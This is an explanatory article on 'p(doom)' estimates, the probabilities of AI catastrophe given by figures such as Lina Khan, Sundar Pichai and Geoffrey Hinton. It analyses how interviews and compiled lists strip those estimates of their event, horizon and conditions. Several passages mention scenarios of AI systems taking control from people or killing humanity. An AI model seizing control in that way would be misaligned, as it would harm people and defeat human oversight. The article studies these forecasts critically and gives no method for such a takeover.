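# AI catastrophe probabilities stated by executives, pioneers and officials, and the lists that compile them

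## What p(doom) means and what a complete probability statement contains

"P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence (AI) causing a catastrophe. In probability theory, P(X) is the probability of X. "Doom" has no fixed meaning, and speakers use it for outcomes ranging from human extinction to a future in which people survive but are no longer in charge. Since 2023, interviewers have asked company executives, scientists and public officials for their p(doom). Many answered with a percentage, and editors, campaigners and chart makers have listed those percentages together, often in order of size.

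Tim Tyler, a programmer, was presumably the first person to use the term "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site where members of the "rationalist" community try to put numbers on their beliefs. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against the term, similarly traces it to an inside joke among rationalists at the end of the 2000s. Tyler was commenting on a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some people have since credited Yudkowsky with coining the term, but he wants people to stop using it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a later LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which he complains that he had spent two decades telling people not to trade guesses about AI's arrival date at parties, and that they then took up p(doom) instead.

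OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Within months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, were warning the public about AI. By the end of the year newspapers were explaining p(doom) to general readers.

Hinton, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Lina Khan are the four speakers whose figures appear in nearly every collection. Hinton helped invent the technology, doing much of the early work on neural networks, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude models. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX and has his own company selling AI. Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the United States agency for competition and consumer protection, which gave her legal powers over AI companies. People collect their answers because of these positions. Readers take a percentage from one of them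 as testimony, or even as an admission, which they would not do if a stranger gave the same number.

A compilation is any table, ranked list, chart or article that puts several people's figures side by side. Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has a table of several dozen names, each with a percentage and most with a date. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the present course of AI development, ranks well-known people's figures in the same list as the risks of Russian roulette and shark attacks. People also share charts online, and journalists write round-ups such as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which appeared in September 2026 after posts by Anthropic researchers, including Evan Hubinger, had made news.

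### A degree of belief

Someone who gives a p(doom) of 20 percent is reporting a state of mind. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, the speaker does not mean that doom has followed in a fifth of similar cases, and does not claim to have a formal model that produces the number. The explainer compares the speaker to a sports fan who gives a team a 20 percent chance of winning and would therefore bet at odds of 4 to 1 against it, even if the two teams have never played each other. It also acknowledges that a person's figure can change with whatever they happen to be thinking about, without any new information.

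This is very different from the probabilities that people meet in insurance or medicine. Cosmos Institute contrasts it with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. The betting analogy also has a problem, because a bet on the apocalypse is worth nothing to the winner. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* points this out but still defends the number, provided that people define it carefully. Numbers are useful because "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1 percent to one speaker and something far higher to another.

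In the comments under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post by the writer Isaac King, one sceptic guessed that any stated figure is accurate to within a factor of ten at best. King replied that around 10 percent this would still give a range of roughly 1 to 50 percent. The range comes from multiplying and dividing the odds by ten. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, so the upper end is 10 to 9 (about 53 percent) and the lower end is 1 to 90 (about 1 percent). The factor of ten is only a guess, but if the true error is anywhere near that large, two people listed at 10 and 15 percent may not actually disagree.

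### The event

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed four possible meanings of the phrase: AI kills us within 5 to 10 years; AI kills us within 80 to 200 years; we die shortly after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work); or we die shortly after superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. He added that there were about ten more. The choice matters because people may be disagreeing about whether today's language models can become AGI at all under one meaning, and about whether anyone can make a superintelligence safe under another. King also mentioned that it is unclear what "doom" refers to, though in all four of these meanings it is death.

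Published definitions of p(doom) differ. In The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, it is the strength of a person's belief that a superintelligence will kill all humans in the coming decades. Axios defines it more widely, as the chance of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, and notes that some speakers include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" more widely still. In the definition that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* made familiar, it means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which need not kill anyone. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that many people who care most about the far future would count it as an existential catastrophe if AGI took power from humans while human welfare rose rapidly. As *Taboo p(doom)* remarks,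 two people can therefore give the same figure while one expects everyone to be killed and the other expects a slow loss of influence in which people live very well. The two dangers probably call for different remedies.

The confusion can also hide agreement, as one of King's readers showed with an invented conversation. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90 percent, meaning that humanity will probably lose power to AI; she is not especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob holds nearly the same view of the future and puts the loss of power at 95 percent. But he takes "doom" to mean killing, so he gives his p(doom) as 5 percent and says that building AI is worth the risk. Alice now believes that Bob thinks a loss of power is unlikely. A compilation would list them 85 points apart, but neither percentage measures their real disagreement, which is over whether losing power is an acceptable result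 of building AI.

Speakers also differ on which causes of a catastrophe they count. Axios describes two broad paths, people using very capable AI as a weapon and people losing control of it, and a speaker may have only one of them in mind. Some speakers include dangers that have little to do with AI. When a reader asked King where nuclear war or a pandemic belonged, he agreed that this was another source of misunderstanding, since one person's high figure might rest on bioterrorism while the listener takes it as a claim about AI. The same reader later offered hypothetical numbers, including a 5 percent chance that AI directly causes an avoidable doom and a 50 percent chance that humans cause one with or without AI, and asked what single figure they added up to. No single figure works, because a person with those beliefs could honestly answer 5 percent when asked about AI and 50 percent or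 more when asked about the fate of humanity.

### The horizon

The horizon is the period within which the event would have to happen. A longer horizon can't lower the probability, since everything that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2100. How much it raises the probability depends on how the speaker expects the risk to change over time. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would become 27 percent over thirty (1 − 0.9³), but few people who think about AI expect a constant yearly risk. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who expect current language models to fall short of AGI but think real AGI will be hard to align, meaning hard to give the aims its makers intend. They may give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100.

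Some speakers set no time limit. According to King, the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future. The chance of doom soon after AGI is about the same as the chance of doom ever if the first AGI rapidly becomes superintelligent and gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, because nearly all the danger then falls in the few years after it appears. Another comment under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of King's post makes this point and adds that people now worry about a much greater variety of threats.

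### The condition

A condition is something the speaker assumes before giving the number. "If we build superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent" is a conditional figure. It contains no claim about whether anyone will build superintelligence. The definition of p(doom) may itself include a condition. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, for example, asks for the probability of doom given AGI and calls it P(doom), whereas the definition in The Spectator has no condition.

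The link between the two sorts of figure is a standard piece of probability theory. For a horizon that ends in year T:

P(doom by T) = P(superintelligence by T) × P(doom by T | superintelligence by T) + P(doom by T without superintelligence by T)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term covers routes that need no superintelligence, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with help from a weaker system. The two forecasters below are imaginary, their numbers are invented, and both use a horizon of 2050.

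| Invented figures | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of superintelligence by 2050 | 60% | 15% |
| Chance of doom by 2050 if it arrives by then | 20% | 80% |
| Contribution of this route | 12% | 12% |
| Chance of doom by 2050 if it does not arrive by then | 2% | 1% |
| Contribution of other routes | 0.8% | 0.85% |
| Unconditional chance of doom by 2050 | 12.8% | 12.85% |

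Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of doom by 2050 at about 13 percent. The first thinks superintelligence is likely and fairly manageable, while the second thinks it is unlikely but would very probably be fatal. One of Yudkowsky's complaints in his thread is that people who give the same number may have wildly different models. If an interviewer asks the first forecaster about 2050 and asks the second what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence, a compilation would list 13 percent for one and 80 percent for the other, even though both would still answer 13 percent for 2050.

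A reader cannot work out the unconditional probability from the conditional one without knowing how likely the speaker thinks the condition is. "20 percent if superintelligence arrives" implies only that this route contributes between 0 and 20 percent. The deadlines also have to match, because the formula uses the chance of doom by *T*. If a forecaster expects superintelligence in 2048, only two years remain for things to go wrong before 2050, so a conditional figure with no time limit would make the product too large.

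Yudkowsky asks for "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom given that people adopt some policy. The post that reproduces his thread suggests separating the chance of doom if we build superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the overall chance of doom, because the difficulty of the problem and the competence of humanity are different questions. A commenter there objected that developers will not build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number could greatly overstate the danger. He also predicted that people would quote the conditional probability as if it were a forecast of what will happen on the current path.

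### Whose judgment, and on what day

King also mentions the gap between a person's "inside view" and their "ultimate" probability. The first of these is an independent impression, what someone concludes from their own reasoning before adjusting for what others think. The second is an all-things-considered estimate, the probability they give after also weighing the views of other informed people. Suppose an engineer finds the arguments for catastrophe strong and, left to herself, would say 60 percent. She knows that several colleagues she respects say 5. She may settle on 25, and both 60 and 25 are sincere answers to "What is your p(doom)?" The difference matters to anyone who averages a list, because all-things-considered estimates already contain other people's opinions, and an average of them counts the same opinions more than once. (The terms are not universal: *Yudkowsky on "Don't use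 p(doom)"* uses "all-things-considered" for the unconditional figure.)

King's list omits the statement date, the day on which the person gave the figure. A complete statement needs this date because people change their minds and because many time horizons start on the day the person speaks. "Within ten years", said in 2023, means by 2033. If a list instead gives an access date in 2026, the day an editor looked up the source, readers will place the deadline in 2036.

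### A statement with most of its parts

Some estimates come close to the full specification. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, written for a research project at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out six premises and gives about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six hold. This specifies the event, its cause and its horizon. The draft also calls the figure subjective and highly unstable, and attributes it to its author, not the institution. But it moves, almost in passing, from "5 percent from scenarios in which the six premises hold" to "5 percent from misaligned, power-seeking AI", and a commenter pointed to this step. The two are equal only if almost none of the danger comes from scenarios in which a premise fails. That amounts to setting the last term in the formula above to zero.

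A survey question can specify both the event and its cause. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two such questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Both asked about a future worth drastically less than it could have been. One gave the cause as too little technical safety research, and the other as AI systems that do not do what their operators intend. In 2023 he made a chart of views with many more dimensions. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* mentions both the questions and the chart, and calls the chart too complex to use as a regular measure of opinion. A commenter under the same post argued that a question like this must first be simple enough to get across in a tweet or a shouted conversation at a house party.

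## How an interview question becomes a number: Lina Khan and others who were asked

Podcasts are poorly suited to careful probability statements, yet many of the best-known figures come from them. Lina Khan's is a useful first example because the whole exchange takes only a few lines. She gave it on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast hosted by Kevin Roose, a columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who runs the publication Platformer. The episode, *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition*, came out on 10 November 2023, while she was chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to its description, the interview was about how the agency regulates AI and whether her tactics against big technology companies were working.

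### Four turns and a number

Some way into the interview, Khan said she was grateful that risks of this kind were not her job. At the end the hosts asked her for the probability that AI "will kill us all". She didn't give one, and only hedged in the direction of lower risk. They asked, "Are you zero?" She replied, "Maybe like 15%." (The wording comes from a machine-made transcript, so the "maybe" and the "like" are less certain than the number, which The Atlantic later printed too.)

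Khan's answer was a number and two words of hesitation, so only the Hard Fork hosts' question specifies that the 15 percent is the probability of AI causing everybody's death. The hosts set no deadline or condition, and Khan added neither. Amodei chose his own words when he gave a figure of 25 percent on an Axios stage in 2025. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as giving the chance that things go "really, really badly". If the hosts had used that phrase, Khan might have given a higher number, and it would have appeared in the same column of the same lists.

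Her hedge gave a direction but no size. "Lower risk" has to be lower than something, and she didn't say what.

Khan hedged at first, but the follow-up question "Are you zero?" led her to give a number. Few careful people would say yes, because a probability of zero means certainty that the catastrophe cannot happen. The investor Marc Andreessen is an exception, listed at 0 percent in Wikipedia's table. A guest who says no has admitted to some positive probability and will sound evasive if she won't say how much, though Khan could still have answered "no, but low".

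Fifteen percent is an odd number for someone hedging towards lower risk. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, published by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or to similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. Khan's figure is three times the median, for a narrower event. She may have been comparing herself with the very high figures that some researchers had given that year, she may have believed the danger was about one in seven, or 15 may be what people say when they want to sound neither alarmed nor dismissive. A follow-up question, such as whether she would have been surprised to hear herself say 3 percent, could have helped to separate these readings, but the hosts had reached the end of the interview.

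### What "Khan: 15%" leaves out

In the 29 November 2026 version of Wikipedia's table, Khan's row has "c. 15%", a description of her as former chair of the FTC, and no date. Only the "c." reflects her hesitation. PauseAI's ranking also includes her.

The story of the figure also changed a little in the retelling. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for The Atlantic, Wong (2025) used Khan as an example of how the question had spread beyond Silicon Valley and wrote that she "put hers at 15 percent". "Hers" suggests that Khan already had a figure, but she produced it when the podcast's hosts pressed her, 21 months before Wong's article. Two days after the article appeared, Celerity, a member of the discussion board Democratic Underground, reposted the passage.

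Khan is in these lists because of her office, and readers who see "FTC chair: 15%" may guess that the agency had looked into the matter. The more serious omission is therefore her remark to the hosts that it was somebody else's responsibility. At work she dealt with other kinds of AI problems. *Departing FTC chairwoman Lina Khan warns against 'AI hype'* (Combs, 2025) reports that she complained at the Brookings Institution, in her last days as chair, that companies exaggerate what AI tools can do. She mentioned consumer-protection cases that the FTC had brought over business opportunities supposedly based on AI.

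Someone can consistently think that today's products are oversold and that later systems might be lethal. But Khan had investigators and case files to support what she said about hype, and nothing in the exchange suggests that she had similar support for the 15 percent.

### Pichai gives no number and Fridman's is listed

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, was asked a similar question on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025. The podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* has a chapter headed "P(doom)". Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts long interviews, called the concept ridiculous and then explained it as the probability that AGI, and after it artificial superintelligence, "might destroy all of human civilization". This differs slightly from what the Hard Fork hosts asked about, since civilization could collapse and leave many people alive.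 Fridman said his own p(doom) was about 10 percent and asked Pichai for his.

Pichai argued that the risk partly regulates itself. A large organisation can achieve almost anything if everyone in it is working towards the same goal, he said. It is very hard to organise all of humanity that way, but in his view, if p(doom) is high, everybody will at some point have a reason to bring it down. He concluded that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

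He is talking about two probabilities. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if people make no special effort to prevent it, and let *h* be the chance that, where a catastrophe would otherwise have happened, they make the effort and it works. Then:

P(doom) = r × (1 − h)

As a hypothetical example, if the underlying risk is 40 percent and the chance of a successful response is 90 percent, p(doom) is 4 percent. If the chance of a successful response is only 50 percent, p(doom) is 20 percent. Pichai described the underlying risk as pretty high and had a lot of faith in a successful response, but that isn't enough to calculate a particular figure.

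The argument also has a gap, because people respond to dangers they can see, and a risk may be high without looking high to enough of them. The answers in Wikipedia's table range from 0 to above 99 percent, which suggests that people are not close to agreeing on the size of the problem. Even if everyone recognises a danger, they may have too little time to act.

Fridman didn't press Pichai for a number. He agreed that people pull together once a threat becomes concrete, then brought up the probability of doom without AI. He thought AI might help prevent some of the other ways people could destroy themselves. On this view, a 10 percent p(doom) with AI might be good news if the chance without it were 15 percent. Pichai agreed. We can't know whether "Are you zero?" would have got a number out of him, since he is practised at interviews and might have dodged again. Khan has a row and Pichai doesn't,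 but that difference may owe as much to the interviewers' persistence as to what the two of them believe.

Wikipedia's table lists Fridman at 10 percent, with the date of his interview with Pichai. The reference links to the transcript, at the sentence where Fridman sets up his question. The table leaves out his comparison with a world without AI.

Editors don't always require a number from the guest. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are both in the table at ">0%", with notes that quote Altman's "Big enough to take seriously" and Hassabis's "Worth researching really carefully". Pichai's answer, "Actually pretty high", is stronger than either, so its vagueness can't explain his absence from the table.

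Another row includes a figure alongside reasoning close to Pichai's. The developer of the website 15.ai, who goes by the name 15, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction by 2100 due to AI was below 1 percent, because humanity would always find ways to intervene. The estimate specifies an event, a time horizon and a probability, and a reader can tell that the probability already accounts for the human response.

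### Shows that ask routinely

Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a show on which he argues with guests about whether AI will destroy humanity. He calls himself an AI doomer, meaning he sees a roughly 50 percent chance that advanced AI kills everyone within our lifetimes. Four of the 39 rows in Wikipedia's table cite the show. The guests in those rows are Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; Andrew Critch, who founded the Center for Applied Rationality; the political streamer Destiny; and David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto who once led a safety team at Anthropic.

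| Guest | Figure in Wikipedia's table | Date in the table | Title of the cited episode, as the reference gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | 85% | 15 November 2024 | Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira: Will AI Extinction Be Fast Or Slow? |
| Duvenaud | 85% | 18 April 2025 | Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom) |
| Buterin | 12% | 12 August 2025 | VITALIK vs. AI DOOMER |
| Destiny | 5% | 17 February 2026 | Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End |

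A figure given in a debate has some support that Khan's never had. The host disagrees with many of his guests and has time to find out why they hold their views, which makes it harder for them to give a number without explaining it. The figures from the show are not all high, and include 5 and 12 percent as well as two of 85 percent.

The titles are a reason for some caution, though. A professor's 85 percent makes a better headline than "it depends", so the show has an incentive to get a number, preferably a striking one. Destiny apparently changed his figure during the conversation, but his row on Wikipedia, which cites about fifteen seconds of the transcript, has a single number and doesn't indicate where he started. He may have heard a good argument and updated on it. He may also have been giving ground to a persistent host, in which case the number is a poorer guide to what he would answer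 a week later.

Besides Khan's figure, Hard Fork has supplied the table with undated estimates from its hosts, 5 to 15 percent for Roose and 5 percent for Newton. The two often return to the subject on the show. In December 2024 they reported from an AI conference where existential doom was on everyone's mind, and the show has also joked about the format by asking "What's Your P(Dyson Sphere)?" (A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure around a star that would capture its energy.) Journalists who regularly ask AI researchers about the danger have probably absorbed much of what those researchers think, so the hosts' figures are presumably closer to all-things-considered estimates than to independent impressions.

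Shapira, whose figure is just as public as theirs, has no row.

### A senator asks the room

Roose's New York Times article on p(doom), "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric", is dated 6 December 2023. On the same day in Washington, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held the eighth of his AI Insight Forums, at which senators listened to invited experts. This one covered long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios". Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported, from sources in the room, that he opened by asking every participant for their p(doom), which Axios explained as the probability of AGI "being disastrous for humanity". One participant called the moment "kind of surreal" and told Axios that answers varied widely or that people declined to give one.

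Schumer confirmed to Axios that p(doom) had come up, but declined to give his own number. Only unnamed sources said that he asked everyone in the room. The question isn't in his prepared remarks, so he may well have added it on the day. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, hoped for a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and begged his guests to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, spoke of research to reduce existential risk, again without any figures.

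One would expect a wide spread of answers from the guest list. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Schumer's office, includes contributions from Yoshua Bengio; Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wikipedia's table lists the founder of Bourgon's institute at above 95 percent and a co-founder of Casado's firm at 0. But it has no rows for Bourgon or Casado, and Bengio's figure comes from an interview five months before the forum. If Axios' sources are right, Schumer put the question to a whole room of experts, and the table includes none of the answers they gave there.

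The senators couldn't report percentages, so the public heard only general descriptions. Schumer told reporters that some participants had been less alarmed than he expected, which could mean 20 percent where he had expected 50, or 1 percent where he had expected 10. Senator Todd Young, another of the hosts, remarked in the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* (2023) that it would be easy to sort the risk "in a binary fashion" into doomsday level and not doomsday level. Giving a percentage is one way to avoid sorting it that way.

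Khan appears to be the only person in the table who gave a figure while in charge of an agency that regulates AI companies. The table lists Paul Christiano as a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, but he gave his 50 percent figure in May 2023, before the institute existed. Politicians have more often asked the question, as Schumer did, and as the former British chancellor Sajid Javid did when he and Hinton discussed Hinton's estimate on the radio.

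### Does a number commit the speaker?

People who ask for a probability usually argue that a number commits a speaker to more than an adjective does. Anyone can compare a percentage with the one the same person gives later, or with what that person does.

Pichai used one phrase that sounds reassuring and another that sounds alarming, so a listener could reasonably take his answer to mean 2 percent or 30 percent. To give a figure, he would have had to decide how much his faith in humanity reduces the underlying risk. Two figures would have been better still, one for the underlying risk and one for that reduction.

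Khan's number was informative too. If the hosts had let her stop at "lower risk", most listeners would probably have assumed she meant a few percent, not 15. But it is hard to see what she committed herself to by giving it. She offered no reasons that she might later have to defend or give up, and she set no deadline. She had also just said that the danger was outside her job, so her conduct at the FTC cannot count for or against her estimate, and the most anyone could do is ask her again.

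An interview can also record some of the reasoning behind a number. In July 2023 Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he "got around, like, 20 per cent". The ABC also reported two of the estimates behind that figure: a 50 percent probability that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade, and a better than 50 percent likelihood that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25 percent, which is higher than his figure. He may have allowed for the chance that such an attack fails, or he may only have been rounding. An interviewer could ask him which it was, but could not question Khan's 15 percent in the same way because she gave no steps for it.

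## Geoffrey Hinton's figures from 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton has repeatedly given interviewers a probability of AI catastrophe since 2023. His usual figure is 10 to 20 percent, but he has given it for at least three different outcomes. The table lists his main statements in date order. A dash means that neither Hinton nor the reports of his answer gave a deadline.

| Date | Occasion | Event | Horizon | Answer |
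|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS interview | AI wiping out humanity | – | "Not inconceivable", no number |
| 2023 | Warnings around his departure from Google | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | – | About 10% |
| June 2024 | Question session at METR | "The existential threat" | – | Above 50% on his own view, 10–20% after weighing other people's |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4, Today | Human extinction | Thirty years, according to press reports | 10–20% |
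| 2025 | CBS interview | AI taking control from people | – | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | AI killing all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| September 2026 | NDTV interview | Catastrophic harm | – | 10–20% |
| October 2026 | Guardian interview | Human extinction | The coming decades | 10–20% |

### From "not inconceivable" to 10 percent

In March 2023, a few weeks before Hinton left Google, a CBS interviewer asked him for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity" and told him he was free to laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, put the answer between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable" and that he would leave it there. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes the exchange because news articles were repeating those two words without the question. Hinton came up with the phrase while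 trying to avoid giving a percentage, though it sounds like a considered warning when quoted alone.

Hinton first gave a figure later in 2023, according to ifeng's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report on his dispute with the head of the chip maker Nvidia. He spoke of a roughly 10 percent chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity. Later articles use this figure as the baseline for everything he has said since. It is a poor baseline for an extinction figure, because "catastrophic consequences" could include many disasters that people would survive.

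### Two figures in one answer

On 27 June 2024, Hinton took questions at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, he said he thought the risk of "the existential threat" was more than 50 percent. He said he didn't usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that a plausible number that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know" would be "sort of 10 to 20%".

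The first figure is his independent impression and the second his all-things-considered estimate, so he can sincerely hold both. Ordinary assumptions can produce the large gap between them. Suppose he took a weighted average of his own view, at 50 percent, and everybody else's, at 5 percent, the median in the AI Impacts survey. Giving his own view a ninth of the weight would produce 10 percent (50 × 1/9 + 5 × 8/9), and giving it a third would produce 20 percent (50 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3). Hinton described no such calculation, but those weights are believable for a man who knows many other experts and considers himself "slightly depressive", as he put it in the same session.

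His reason for the higher figure was that "we haven't got a clue", which he thought made 50 percent a good number. He moderated it because other people believed they did have some clue. But ignorance gives 50 percent only if there are exactly two possibilities. With three (everyone dies, people survive under the control of AI, people survive and stay in charge), the same reasoning gives each a third. At least part of his private estimate of "more than 50 percent" came from his belief that nobody knows much about what will happen, rather than from inside knowledge of AI.

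Several sources quote only one of Hinton's two METR figures. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes only the "more than 50 percent". It accurately introduces the quotation as Hinton's personal estimate, but ends it just before he explains why he doesn't give that number in public. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, the reference list for a video, also gives only the higher figure. Both of the Axios articles from September 2026 give only the lower range. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* has neither figure in its note on Hinton. It instead mentions that he "recently" called good outcomes for humanity "Kinda 50-50" and had earlier said 10 percent. (An even chance of a good outcome is very different from an even chance of extinction, because many people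 may survive a bad outcome.) Wikipedia's table is unusual in giving both METR figures and labeling each.

Hinton gave both numbers within a few sentences of each other, but readers who see them separately can easily mistake them for a change of mind. JLW Newsletter (2026), a small publication, made this mistake and found the "shift from 50% to 15%" telling.

The If Anyone Builds It page also corrects Hinton's remark at METR, made while going through the range of expert opinion, that Yudkowsky is 99.999 percent confident in doom. According to the page, so many nines would be an insane degree of confidence. The difference between 95 and 99.999 percent hardly matters in a simple average of many people's estimates, but the correction shows that an all-things-considered estimate depends on what the speaker believes others think, which may be wrong.

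### "Not really" and "If anything"

Six months later, Hinton appeared on BBC Radio 4's Today programme, guest-edited by Sajid Javid. Asked whether his views on a possible AI apocalypse had changed, he said, "Not really, 10% to 20%," the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in December 2024. When Javid remarked that the estimate was going up, Hinton replied, "If anything," and added that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves. The only example he could think of in which the less intelligent party is in control was a baby and its mother. He said it had taken a lot of evolution to make that possible.

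The Guardian ran the story under a headline about Hinton shortening the odds. Currier (2024) reproduced the story's opening on an ethics blog on 27 December, in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. A move from 10 percent (9 to 1 against) to 20 percent (4 to 1 against) would count as shortening in a bookmaker's terms. NDTV quoted Hinton's "Not really" but still called the new range an increase.

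The headline has some support. The top of Hinton's range is double the 10 percent he gave in 2023, and he did not dispute Javid's remark. He also told the programme that progress had been "much faster than I expected", which is a reason to expect a higher estimate.

But Hinton's direct answer was "Not really". "If anything" means that any change is in the direction the other person suggests, without conceding that there has been one. He had given the same range at METR in June, so his public figure did not change between June and December. The older 10 percent was for catastrophic consequences, a broader category than the extinction in the headline. "Shortens odds" is therefore defensible as a comparison with 2023 but misleading as news. A reader in December 2024 would have concluded that something had recently made Hinton more worried, when what he told the programme was closer to the opposite.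 The JLW Newsletter reported the same 10 to 20 percent as a fall, and the Guardian reported it as a rise.

NDTV and the Guardian both put quotation marks around Hinton's "10% to 20%" but not around the thirty-year deadline, which may have come from the programme's question or from another part of the interview. Others have nevertheless repeated the deadline with the number. For example, The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* opens with a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades before asking five experts for their own opinions (three answered no).

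### A takeover in 2025

In a CBS interview the next year, Hinton gave the same range for a different event, AI systems taking over. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him as putting a "10% to 20% chance" on this and regretting that it meant he agreed with Elon Musk. He was describing systems that become much smarter than people and "just take control away from us", and he didn't mention deaths or a deadline.

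Hinton gave 10 to 20 percent both for an AI takeover and for an AI deliberately killing everyone. The chance of a takeover should be higher, unless nearly every takeover ends with everybody dead, because an AI that deliberately killed everyone would have to be beyond human control. Hinton may believe that a takeover would almost always be fatal, but more likely the range is too coarse to register the difference, and he told CBS as much. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, another report of the interview, quotes him calling the figure "just a wild guess". He would defend a much wider range, saying that pretty much all the experts agree that the probability is above 1 percent and below 99. Prominent exceptions include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and whom Wikipedia's table lists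 at below 0.01 percent.

### Ten percent within a decade

In September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton on BBC Newsnight about a figure from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had posted that he put the risk of extinction above 10 percent. According to NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable*, she asked whether Hinton thought AI had a "greater than 10% chance" of killing everyone within ten years.

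Hinton said the risk was hard to estimate because people had never before created beings that might soon be smarter than they are. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* gives the fullest account of the rest of his answer. He thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent. He called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knew how to arrive at a sensible one. When Derbyshire asked whether he was talking about AI killing all humans, he said yes.

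Derbyshire put Hubinger's estimate to Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable", meaning that a sensible person might hold that view. He didn't say that 10 percent was his own figure, and he could have said the same of 5 or 20 percent if she had offered him those. She had also asked about a chance *greater* than 10 percent, and he replied about 10. The clip that Newsnight posted left out some of this context. It quotes Derbyshire repeating his answer back to him, and she doesn't mention the decade. "Hinton: 10%" would be a fair summary of that clip, but a poor summary of an interview in which he was assessing someone else's estimate.

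### A decade against thirty years

Ten percent looks like the bottom of Hinton's old range, and a reader might conclude that he had become a little calmer. The horizons are different, though. One way to compare them is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If *p* is the probability of the event over *m* years, the probability over *n* years is then:

P(n years) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n/m)

The part in brackets is the chance of getting through the first period. For a 10 percent risk over thirty years, the chance of getting through all three decades is 0.9. With the same risk in each decade, the chance of getting through one is the cube root of 0.9, or about 0.965, so the risk per decade is about 3.5 percent. The other rows use the same method.

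| Figure and horizon | Implied risk per decade | Implied risk over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in thirty years (Today, low end) | 3.5% | 10% |
| 20% in thirty years (Today, high end) | 7.2% | 20% |
| 10% in ten years (Newsnight) | 10% | 27% |
| 20% in twenty years (Thompson interview) | 10.6% | 28% |

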